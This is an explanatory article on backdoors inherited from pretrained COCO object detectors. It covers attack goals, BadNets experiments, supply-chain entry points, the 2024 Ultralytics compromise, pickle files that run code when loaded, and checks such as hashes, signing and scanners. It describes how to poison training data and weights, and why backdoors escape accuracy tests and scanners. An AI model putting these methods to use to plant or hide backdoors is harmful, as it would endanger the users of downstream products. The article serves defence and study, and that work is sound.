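# Backdoors inherited from pretrained COCO object detectors

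## Pretrained COCO detectors, fine-tuning and backdoors

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a rectangular box, a class such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many teams that need a detector download a checkpoint, a file of weights that somebody else has trained on a large public dataset, and train it further on a smaller set of their own images. This further training is called fine-tuning. The public dataset is usually COCO (Common Objects in Context).

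A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A team that fine-tunes a COCO checkpoint containing a backdoor may inherit it without handling a tampered image. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how detectors work and on which weights fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

### COCO and why teams start from it

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) presented the dataset in *Microsoft COCO* as a collection of everyday scenes, with objects in their natural surroundings. They counted 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images, and crowd workers did much of the labelling. The paper lists 91 object types, but the published data use only 80 of them, as Voxel51's *coco 2017* page notes. The standard 2017 split has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images. The class list in *COCO Dataset*, documentation from Ultralytics,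 the company behind the current YOLO detectors, runs from person, bicycle and car to toothbrush. It includes stop signs but no other road signs, and no safety helmets.

A team that wants to detect helmets starts from COCO anyway, because much of what a detector learns there (edges, textures, the outline of a person, where one object ends and the next begins) is useful for other objects too. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) added COCO to the training data of a detector for PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, and its accuracy score rose from 73.2% to 78.8%. Roboflow's *the COCO dataset* (2026) calls this kind of transfer COCO's biggest practical use, since it cuts the number of images a team must label. Roboflow sells tools for that job, but the reasoning is standard. Starting from COCO also takes very little work, since Ultralytics' software downloads the COCO weights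 for its YOLO26 models automatically the first time a user names them.

### Inside a detector

Every common detector design begins with a backbone, a stack of layers that turns the pixels into a grid of features. Ren and colleagues started their backbone from weights trained on ImageNet, a large dataset for classifying whole images, and later designs have often done the same. A COCO checkpoint can therefore carry weights from two earlier rounds of training, first on ImageNet and then on COCO.

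Faster R-CNN is the best-known two-stage detector, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes it as a leading choice where accuracy matters. In the first stage, a small region proposal network slides over the feature grid. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network estimates whether it contains an object of any class and how to shift and stretch the box to fit. A 1000 × 600 pixel image yields roughly 20,000 anchors, and the detector keeps the best few hundred as proposals. In the second stage, the head takes the features inside each proposal, assigns a class or "background", and refines the box.

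One-stage detectors such as YOLO skip region proposals, which favours speed. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos et al., 2021) describes the basic scheme, in which the detector divides the image into a grid of cells and each cell predicts boxes and classes directly.

Both designs tend to output several boxes for the same object. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Software commonly does this separately for each class. So if a detector places a "stop sign" box and a "speed limit" box on the same sign, both stay in the output, which matters when measuring attacks.

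DETR avoids the duplicates by design. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, gave the network a fixed number of learned "object queries", far more than the seven or so objects in a typical COCO image. Each query outputs either one object or "no object". During training, an algorithm finds the best-fitting one-to-one pairing between queries and labelled objects, and the leftover queries are trained to output "no object". A second box on the same car would increase the training loss, so the network learns to output only one.

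### A fine-tuning run, step by step

Suppose a team has 2,000 photographs of building sites, with boxes labelled "helmet" or "bare head". It loads a COCO checkpoint and asks for a detector with two classes instead of 80. The checkpoint's final class layer has the wrong shape for this, so the software creates a new one with random weights and copies nearly everything else from the checkpoint.

| Part of the detector | Starting weights for the helmet task | During training |
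|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Copied | Updated, unless the team freezes some or all of it |
| Region proposal network (Faster R-CNN) | Copied; it only separates object from background, so the number of classes does not matter | Usually updated |
| Inner layers of the head, or DETR's transformer | Copied | Usually updated |
| Final box layer | Copied in YOLO and DETR; new in the standard Faster R-CNN, which has separate box outputs for each class | Updated |
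| Final class layer | New and random | Updated |

Training then runs batches of site photographs through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Freezing a layer exempts it from these adjustments. Teams freeze layers to save memory, as Ren and colleagues did with the early layers of one backbone, or because they have few images. Layers that aren't frozen may still change little, because teams usually adjust pretrained weights in small steps. Carion and colleagues, for instance, trained DETR's backbone with steps a tenth the size of those for the rest of the network.

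This procedure includes no step designed to remove a backdoor. The site photographs do not contain the trigger, so the training error does not directly penalize the network's response to it. The response may still fade as a side effect of other changes to the network, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### What an attacker may want

A backdoor can make an object detector fail in more ways than an image classifier, which can only give a wrong label. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four attack goals that later work has kept.

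- **Object generation.** The trigger makes the detector report an object that is not there. A small pattern on an empty motorway produces a "person", and a self-driving car brakes in fast traffic.
- **Regional misclassification.** The trigger changes the class of the one object it sits on or near. A sticker on a stop sign turns it into a speed-limit sign.
- **Global misclassification.** A single trigger changes the class of every object in the image. One pattern at the edge of the camera's view turns all the cars and lorries ahead into "persons".
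- **Object disappearance.** The trigger makes the detector miss a real object. A pedestrian carrying the pattern gets no box at all, and the car does not slow down.

### Counting hits, misses and successful attacks

A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5, a common threshold.

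Padilla and colleagues work through an example with 12 photographs and 12 cats. The detector returned 12 boxes, of which 11 matched a cat with an IoU above 0.5 and one was false. It missed one cat. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 11/12, and recall, the share of cats found, is also 11/12. Average precision (AP) also uses the confidence scores. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, the first eight are correct and the ninth is the false one. Precision is therefore 1 up to a recall of 8/12. From there to a recall of 11/12, the highest precision reached is 11/12, and beyond that precision counts as 0. The area under this curve is 0.667 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.917, or about 0.90.

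Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because papers use different IoU thresholds to count a detection as correct. Chan and colleagues use 0.5. COCO's evaluation code, in a copy hosted by Hugging Face, uses ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The usual COCO score averages over all ten, which gives a much lower number for the same detector than using 0.5 alone.

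Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the attacker's intended error occurs. What counts as a case depends on the attacker's goal. For object generation, Chan and colleagues divide the number of false objects that appear on triggers by the number of triggers. For disappearance, they divide the number of objects that vanish by the number that should have been detected, counting an object as vanished when its confidence falls below 0.5.

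For misclassification, ASR alone can mislead. Suppose a detector is shown 100 stop signs with stickers, and it places a "speed limit" box on 95 of them but also keeps a "stop sign" box on 40. The ASR is 95%, yet the output still includes the correct answer for many of those signs, and a cautious driving system might act on it. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class, which is 40% in this example. An attacker wants a high ASR and a low TDR. *BadDet+* reports similar numbers for the misclassification attack from *BadDet* on a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, with an ASR of 99.48% and a TDR of 44.74%.

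### Why an accuracy test does not reveal a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines the attacker's aim as two conditions. The model must reach the accuracy the user requires on the user's validation images, and its output on any input containing the trigger must differ from that of an honestly trained model. An ordinary accuracy test checks only the first condition, because none of its images contain the trigger.

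A backdoor may lower accuracy slightly, but rarely enough to notice. The strongest misclassification attack that Dunnett and colleagues tried on the COCO Faster R-CNN lowered mAP on clean images from 37.0 to 36.22, with an ASR of 99.45%. Someone who downloads that checkpoint has no clean version to compare it with, and a gap of under one point could just as well come from a different training schedule. Testing again after fine-tuning does not help, since the helmet team's test photographs come from the same building sites as its training photographs and also lack the trigger.

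More test images would help only if some of them contained the trigger. Some could, because Dunnett and colleagues cite attacks that use a particular T-shirt or a basketball, and such things do appear in photographs. But the trigger would cause only a few odd errors among the many that any detector makes, and someone would have to look at the errors one by one and notice what those few had in common.

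### Poisoned data, poisoned weights and malicious files

People often run together three problems that call for different checks.

Poisoned training data are images or labels that someone has altered. The attacker in *BadDet* alters a small part of a dataset and publishes the dataset, but takes no part in training. A developer who trains on it then unknowingly produces a backdoored model.

Poisoned weights are the weights of a backdoored model. They can come from poisoned data, but an attacker who controls the training can also change the loss function, as Dunnett and colleagues do, or edit the weights by hand. Weights described as "trained on COCO" can therefore contain a backdoor even when the public copy of COCO is clean, and inspecting the images will not reveal it.

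A model file that runs malicious code when someone loads it is ordinary malware. It attacks the computer, regardless of what the weights do. Storing the model in a format that can hold only numbers prevents this attack but does not remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights, which are numbers.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are subtle changes to an image that fool an honestly trained network. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who has corrupted the training can freely choose the pattern that fools the model, while one facing an honestly trained model has to search for a pattern that works.

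### BadNets and the traffic signs

*BadNets* led the field to see downloaded models as a supply-chain problem. A pretrained network comes from an outside supplier, and the user cannot see how it was made. Gu and colleagues considered users who pay a third party to train a model and users who download a model and adapt it. They tested both cases with traffic signs.

For the attack on outsourced training, Gu and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN and 8,612 images of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs, changed the label to speed limit, and trained on the mixture. They did this separately with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. On clean images, the detector trained without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0%, and the three backdoored detectors had 89.3%,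 87.1% and 90.2%. The backdoored detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then acted as a user who downloads the US network to build a detector for Swedish signs. The Swedish signs came in five classes, so the user widened the last layer from three outputs to five. The user kept the convolutional layers, including the backbone, unchanged and retrained all three fully connected layers of the head from scratch on clean Swedish images. Based on the layer sizes that Gu and colleagues list, the retrained layers hold over 90% of the network's weights.

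| Swedish detector built from | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on images with the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, trigger response × 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| Backdoored, trigger response × 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, trigger response × 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The second row shows the plain transfer test. The backdoored version was slightly more accurate than the honest version on clean images, so a user choosing by accuracy would have preferred it. With the trigger present, it was 8.6 points less accurate. Gu and colleagues traced the effect to groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that became active only when the trigger was present. The user had kept that layer, and the same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish detector.

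The lower rows show what happened when the attacker multiplied the input weights of those neurons before publishing the US network. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, about 25 points below the backdoor-free detector. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract fits this strengthened attack; transfer without the multiplication reduced accuracy much less. The strengthened attack also left accuracy on clean images 4.4 points below that of the backdoor-free detector, which a careful user might have noticed.

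The experiment provides only limited evidence about COCO checkpoints. The user kept the convolutional layers fixed, which helped the attacker, but many fine-tuning runs update them. American and Swedish road signs also resemble each other more than COCO's household objects resemble those on a building site. The Swedish detector did make more mistakes when the trigger was present, but the attacker no longer controlled which ones. Five years later, Chan and colleagues ran the corresponding test on detectors trained on COCO and found that the outcome depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

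Gu and colleagues also examined how an attacker might distribute such a network. The most popular source of pretrained models at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page with 39 models. An attacker could edit the page to add a model or change the link to an existing one. The Zoo published a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for each file, and its download script verified it. People who downloaded a file manually could skip that step, and the published checksum for Network in Network, a well-known model on the list, did not match the available file.

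## How one tampered checkpoint can reach many products

Teams that build object detectors still tend to start from a short list of pretrained models, so an attacker who tampers with one of them can reach many teams at once. This is true even though far more models are now available. The Caffe Model Zoo listed 39 in 2017, and Hugging Face, the largest public hub for trained models, now holds more than two million.

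### How many teams start from the same files

The shared starting point is often the default checkpoint. Ultralytics recommends YOLO26 for new projects, and its example for training on custom data begins by loading `yolo26n.pt`, the smallest COCO-pretrained detector in that family. The software downloads the file automatically, so a user who copies the example gets this checkpoint without visiting a download page. For the older YOLO11, which Ultralytics still recommends for stable production work, Hugging Face lists five COCO detection models, one for each size, and these make up the whole detection family.

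Other common libraries work much the same way. torchvision (the vision library of the PyTorch project), Meta's Detectron2 and the open-source MMDetection all offer COCO checkpoints that download from a project server when the user's code requests them. The libraries also share parts; for example, MMDetection's standard Faster R-CNN configuration starts from torchvision's ImageNet-pretrained backbone.

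Download figures give only a rough idea of how many products derive from each file. In late November 2026, pepy.tech's *ultralytics* page showed 230.4 million downloads of the Ultralytics package, 5.1 million of them in the previous 30 days. Two years earlier, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) gave a total of 61 million. Ultralytics claims 300 million. These figures count downloads of the code, not the weights, and the number of users is far smaller because automated build systems repeatedly reinstall packages. The hub's counter for the YOLO11 weights showed 11,462 downloads in a month, but this is an undercount because the software normally fetches the weights from Ultralytics' own releases, which the hub does not count.

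Older checkpoints stay in use for years. Hugging Face's *DETR (End-to-End Object Detection) model with ResNet-101 backbone*, published in 2020, still had 58,278 downloads in one month in mid-2026, though that is well below the 214,000 shown in 2024 in *Obj Detect*, a list of detectors by hub user dkyazze.

Some users never receive the model file. Ultralytics has an endpoint on Replicate, a model-hosting service, that has run 230,200 times, always with the same `yolo11n.pt` weights. Cloudflare's *detr-resnet-50* offers a COCO-trained DETR for the equivalent of $7.50 per million images. Customers of such services can send test images but cannot inspect the weights or compare the file with another copy.

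Counts of derived models are a closer measure of how far a tampered checkpoint could spread. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked who reused 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. Ultralytics' YOLO11 was fine-tuned most often, with 100 models tagged as its direct descendants. A flag does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Schulz and colleagues investigated scanner alarms on Ultralytics models in 2024 and judged them false, because the scanners had reacted to a harmless command for looking up a function. The figure of 100 is still a useful measure of reuse, but it is certainly too low, because it covers only models that somebody uploaded to the hub with a tag naming the parent. A company that fine-tunes YOLO11 for its own cameras has little reason to upload the result.

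Derived models then gain their own users. A detector for tables in scanned documents is listed as based on DETR and had 206,600 downloads, according to a copy of the hub's data at tech-for-dev. Someone who downloads it to process invoices may never learn that it is based on Meta's DETR. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads across the hub to models at least two rounds of further training or conversion away from the original.

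*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 161 base models account for 98,436 of them, or about 90%. Detectors may be less concentrated around a few base models, but the default settings described above push them in that direction.

Many teams could not quickly tell whether they depend on a particular checkpoint. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 GitHub projects built on pretrained models. Just over half used several such models, and only 21.2% documented them anywhere outside the code. If a checkpoint were found to be tampered with, developers of the remaining projects would have to search their source code to find out whether they used it.

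### Where an attacker could get in

A COCO checkpoint passes through several hands before a product team loads it. The table follows the order in which that happens.

| Entry point | Whom the attacker must compromise | Users at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Someone who labels or hosts COCO, or the copy that a publisher trains on | Users of every checkpoint trained on the altered copy; older checkpoints stay clean |
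| Upstream backbone | The supplier of the ImageNet weights | Users of detectors from every publisher that starts from this backbone |
| Publisher's training run | An employee, or the machines that run the training | Everyone who uses that checkpoint |
| Hub account or download server | Someone with permission to replace the file | Everyone who downloads it between the swap and its discovery |
| Lookalike re-upload | Nobody | Users who pick the wrong copy |
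| Library that fetches the weights | A maintainer, the build system or a publishing token | Everyone who installs the altered release, whichever checkpoint they ask for |

Tampering with the official COCO download today would probably achieve little, because copies have circulated for years and publishers using old ones would be unaffected. Altering one publisher's copy would be more practical. Datasets can also be altered during download. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, noted that ImageNet's website had until recently sent its files without encryption, so someone on the network between server and user could have replaced them.

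An attack on a backbone can reach the users of several publishers at once, because their detectors can contain the same ImageNet weights. But the backdoor must survive the publisher's COCO training as well as the product team's later fine-tuning.

If the tampering happens during the publisher's own training run, signatures and hashes don't help, because the publisher unknowingly signs the bad file. An outsider could repeat the training and compare how the two models behave, but this takes a lot of computing power. Training DETR with the ResNet-101 backbone took three days on 16 data-centre GPUs.

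The weights on a hub's official model page can change long after the first release. Meta's *detr-resnet-50* repository on Hugging Face lists a 167 MB weights file that was added years after some of the other files. It came through a pull request, a change that one person proposes and someone with access accepts. The file appears to be a faithful conversion to a safer format, but an attacker who stole the login of someone with access could add a tampered file the same way. According to *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an overview by the security vendor TrendAI, the security firm Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak isolation on Hugging Face's platform in 2023.

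An attacker can upload a lookalike, a tampered copy with a similar name, without breaking into anything, and wait for someone to choose it. Lohn counted at least 40 cases of this between 2017 and 2020 on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. One attacker got more than half a million downloads of malicious code this way. Honest copies are common on model hubs, so a tampered one is less conspicuous. Hugging Face's *DETR (End-to-End Object Detection) model with ResNet-50 backbone* is a copy under another account, with 18 downloads in a month and no sign of tampering. LibreYOLO also repackages DETR, but it states the hash of the source file and reports that its version gives exactly the same outputs. A lookalike would normally reach far fewer people than a tampered file swapped in on the official page, unless a popular tutorial linked to it.

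The library has the widest reach because it selects the file the user gets. Legitimate releases already substitute files. For example, a project that requests the old YOLOv5 from a current Ultralytics release gets an updated checkpoint called YOLOv5u. A malicious release could substitute weights just as quietly, and could also disable any check the library performs. Teams that fix the version they install have some protection. Downloads are also spread across many releases. In pepy.tech's figures for the previous quarter, no single release had more than 4.4% of the downloads, and the second most popular was from the older 8.3 series.

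### Two hundred products and one checkpoint

Suppose 200 products each contain a detector, and each checkpoint has a 1% chance of having been tampered with, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. The table compares three ways the products could share checkpoints, assuming that checkpoints are tampered with independently.

| Arrangement | Average number of affected products | Chance that no product is affected | Products exposed by one tampered file |
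|---|---|---|---|
| 200 checkpoints, one per product | 2 | 13.4% | 1 |
| 10 checkpoints, 20 products each | 2 | 90.4% | 20 |
| 1 checkpoint for all | 2 | 99% | 200 |

The average number of affected products is the same in every row. With separate checkpoints, a few affected products are very likely, but the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 25,000. With one shared checkpoint, there is a 99% chance that no products are affected and a 1% chance that all 200 are.

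In this calculation, a team that makes one product faces a 1% risk whether or not other teams use the same checkpoint. Sharing matters more to anyone responsible for many products, such as an insurer, a regulator or a city that buys traffic cameras from several suppliers. It also helps the attacker, because a single printed sticker could work on every product built from the shared file, while backdoors planted separately in different checkpoints would probably have different triggers. Running two detectors so that one can catch the other's mistakes gives little protection against this attack if both started from the same checkpoint.

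Fine-tuning lowers the number of affected products because a backdoor does not always survive it. With an invented survival rate of 30%, the average falls from 2 affected products to 200 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.6. If all 200 products share one tampered checkpoint, about 60 of them have a working backdoor instead of all 200.

That last figure depends on survival varying independently from team to team, which it may not. Teams that follow the same tutorial run nearly the same training, so a backdoor that survives one team's training will probably survive the others'. In the extreme case, 30% of backdoors survive in every product and 70% survive in none. The average is still 0.6, but now there is a 0.3% chance that all 200 products carry a working backdoor. A low average survival rate across many attacks therefore doesn't rule out one attack that survives in every product.

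The chance of tampering probably also varies between checkpoints. A popular file is a more attractive target, but it also tends to come from an organisation with better security and to have more users who might notice something odd. Which effect is stronger is an open question, so a team that swaps an official checkpoint for an obscure one to avoid attackers could easily increase its risk.

### Incidents so far

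The attack on Ultralytics in December 2024 is the closest documented case. It compromised the company's code and left the weights alone.

On 4 December, an account called openimbot opened two draft pull requests in one of the company's GitHub repositories. Schulz and colleagues report that the attacker had hidden a command in the branch name, and that GitHub's automated build system ran it. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the next step to a cache of files used by the build process, through which malicious code entered two official releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The first stayed online for about 12 hours and the second for one, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

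The code installed a program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on the victim's computer. Ultralytics published two clean releases, but on 7 December the attacker uploaded two more malicious ones directly to PyPI, using an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. When loaded, one of these, 8.3.45, sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, where many teams keep passwords and access tokens. The address that collected data from Linux machines reached its limit of 100 requests in 43 seconds, and 44 of those requests came from GitHub's build machines, which install packages automatically.

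The attacker changed two files in the first releases. One defines the YOLO class, so the malicious code ran whenever a user loaded a model. The other, `downloads.py`, contains functions that fetch files from the internet, including weights. With control of that file, the attacker could have sent altered weights to anyone who requested a COCO checkpoint. Altered weights would have been much harder for victims to notice than the miner, which was discovered within a day, partly because Google Colab banned some of them for suspected abuse. The access tokens stolen on 7 December might also have given access to accounts that publish models. Schulz and colleagues report no such case, but they advised victims to replace their tokens.

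Other known incidents also affected computers and data. TrendAI lists a fake version of torchtriton, a package that PyTorch needs, that copied data from users' machines in 2022. It also cites the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in about 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. TrendAI includes a 2023 entry on models poisoned through cloud storage for software images, but it names no affected model or product, so the entry cannot count as a confirmed case.

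None of these accounts documents a backdoor in the weights of a widely used public vision model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* covers BadBone, a laboratory attack on backbones, and reports that researchers have no record of it in deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor gives no warning like the slowdowns and bans that a miner causes. The lack of confirmed cases could mean either that no such attacks have happened or that nobody has caught them.

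### CSET's proposals and what followed

Lohn had warned of this kind of attack in *Poison in the Well*, three years before the Ultralytics compromise. The paper described how developers trusted shared datasets, pretrained models and software libraries without checking them, and made ten recommendations, mostly to the US government.

Five of Lohn's ten recommendations were about understanding the risk. He wanted defence and intelligence agencies to keep paying for research that finds new attacks, and offices across government to hire staff who know the machine learning supply chain. He also wanted agencies to track who makes and distributes the shared resources, list the ones that critical systems use most, and keep a repository of versions known to be good. The other five, meant to reduce the risk, were contests for detecting tampered models, teams that practise attacks, grants for basic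 security work, international talks on which systems should be off limits, and continued US dominance in making and distributing these resources. He suggested starting the off-limits list with datasets and models for self-driving cars, since attacks on them mainly endanger civilians.

The repository would help users of COCO weights most directly. Lohn saw NIST, the US standards agency, as the natural body to write its criteria. He added that even a plain list of critical files and their hashes would let users verify their downloads.

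Since then, companies and open-source projects have done some of this work. According to TrendAI, SPDX 3.0, a standard format for listing software components, can now record a model's name, authors, datasets and origin. This is close to the inventory that Lohn hoped would make critical components easier to identify. Funders other than Congress have also paid for some of the basic security work. Amazon sponsors a security engineer at PyPI, and Google and the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public body, paid for the provenance records that helped investigators reconstruct the Ultralytics attack.

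Hugging Face now displays results from outside scanners. One of them, from Protect AI, had made four million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. Nguyen and colleagues list the threats it reports: malicious code in the file, hidden changes to the model's architecture, and unsafe operations while the model runs. A backdoor like the one in *BadNets* fits none of these categories, because it consists of ordinary weights in an ordinary architecture.

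Developers' habits seem to have changed less. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring code patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Because every project used a flagged model, the sample may underrepresent more careful developers, and a check that only a few projects perform would not show up as a common pattern. Even so, the result resembles Lohn's 2021 finding that machine learning libraries generally did not verify the files they downloaded.

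Lohn's repository would also have a drawback that his report does not discuss. Approved checkpoints would attract users, so more products would depend on the same few files. If approval cut the chance of tampering in the example from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of affected products would fall from 2 to 0.2. But if all 200 products used the same approved file, one mistake by the reviewers would still expose them all.

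## Checking where a checkpoint came from

A team can learn a good deal about a checkpoint's origin before training on it, and most of the work takes minutes. These checks cover the file and its history, while testing how the detector responds to images requires separate methods.

### Six checks in order

The first step is to download the checkpoint from the publisher's own account or server, using a link in the publisher's documentation instead of a search result. This avoids lookalike copies, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen the publisher's login and replaced the file on the official page.

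Next, the team pins the version, so its code requests one exact release instead of the newest. Hugging Face keeps each model in a git repository, where every change has an identifier that code can use to request the weights as they stood after that change. If a library fetches the weights, the team has to pin the library too. Pinning protects against later swaps, but a team that pins after a swap keeps the tampered file.

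A file hash is a checksum that an attacker cannot realistically match with a different file. As Nesbitt explains in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), a pinned hash shows that the file has not changed since the user recorded the hash, but not that it was the right file to begin with. A hash from a separate source, such as the paper that introduced the model, is better evidence, because an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often edit the hash printed beside it.

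A cryptographic signature deals with that problem. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Someone who breaks into the download server cannot sign a replacement without the private key. Some package registries instead use their own key to sign whatever they receive, and Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) notes that a release uploaded with a stolen token then gets the same signature as a genuine one. The publisher's signature is stronger evidence, though it shows only that someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file.

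The fifth check is the training record. For ordinary software, a signed provenance record can identify the source code, its exact version and the automated process that built the release. A checkpoint should have a similar record of its training data, code and settings. When the Open Source Security Foundation launched its model-signing tool, it wrote that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended to train. A good record identifies the dataset but does not prove that the dataset was clean, and an attacker who controls the training machine can falsify the record.

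The last things to check are the licence and the model card, which is the publisher's description of the model on the download page. The licence determines whether the team may use the weights. The card may name the parent model, the dataset and the test scores, but usually nobody verifies it, and an attacker can copy a good card from another model. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models on Hugging Face had no card, and only 8% gave licence details.

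### A signed checkpoint with poisoned training data

Suppose a publisher trains a detector on a copy of COCO that an attacker has altered. The attacker has pasted a small yellow square on some of the stop signs and changed their labels to "parking meter". The publisher trains as usual, gets a normal mAP on clean validation images, then hashes and signs the checkpoint file.

A user downloads the checkpoint from the official page and pins the version. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the licence allows the intended use. These checks all worked correctly, because the file is the one the publisher made.

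Only the training record could expose the problem. If it includes a hash of the dataset, the user can compare that with the hash of a clean public copy and see that they differ. A record that only names "COCO 2017" would be the same for both copies. A dataset hash would not reveal an attacker's change to the training code. To detect that, the record would also have to cover the code, and somebody would have to read it.

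### Files that run code when they load

PyTorch's standard save function uses pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader follows in order to rebuild an object. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) shows how an attacker can exploit this. One instruction fetches a function by name, others supply its arguments, and an instruction named REDUCE calls it. In a harmless file, that function might rebuild an array of weights, but in the paper's example it is Python's `os.system`, which runs a command on the user's computer. The rest of the model can still load normally, so the victim may notice nothing.

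A safetensors file contains no code for the loader to run. It starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each array, and the numbers follow. However, the format cannot store the state of an unfinished training run or the network's architecture, so the user needs trusted code that builds the network and then fills in the numbers.

Casey and colleagues examined 22,834 model files from popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2024 and classed 59% as unsafe. That figure includes formats such as ONNX, where their attack works only if the victim separately runs text hidden in the file's metadata. PyTorch's format and plain pickle made up about 38%. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies counted different things, so they do not measure a trend.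 Pickle remains common for detectors, and Ultralytics' YOLO11 checkpoints use it.

Actual attacks seem to be rare. Casey and colleagues traced what 12,973 model files did while loading and found 14 malicious ones. Nine opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer, and several of the others looked like experiments.

Restricted loaders, such as the one included in PyTorch, are a compromise. They let a pickle file call only functions on an approved list, but they often reject harmless detectors because YOLO files use some less common functions to rebuild parts of the network, such as the head. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 36 of 51 harmless YOLO models.

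### How well malware scanners work

Hubs also scan pickle files for suspicious instructions without running them. Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
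| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could scan. This makes the three older tools look better than they are, because none of them could scan seven malicious files whose packaging hid the code from scanners but not from the software that loads the model.

Many of the false alarms involve object detectors. Of the files Qin and colleagues collected, Hugging Face had labelled 21 "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, and most were fine-tuned YOLO models. They use `getattr`, a standard Python function that attackers can also use. DITTO avoids most such alarms by recording how the file would use each function and asking a language model whether that is normal for loading a model. The result depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although Qin and colleagues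 describe those as harmless demonstrations of an attack.

None of these scanners can detect a backdoor, because they examine a file's instructions, and a backdoored YOLO11 file may differ from a clean one only in its weights. A "safe" label means only that loading the file is unlikely to harm the computer.

### Model signing and bills of materials in 2026

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the procedure. The software hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, and the service records the identity and signature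 in a public log. A publisher who watches the log can spot signatures made by someone else.

Signing systems can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a bug in Sigstore that let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

A signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign the weights but not the configuration files and code around them. Any change to the weights after signing requires a new signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem for quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. When a team converts a signed detector to run on a camera's chip, the publisher's signature likewise no longer matches, and someone has to vouch for the conversion.

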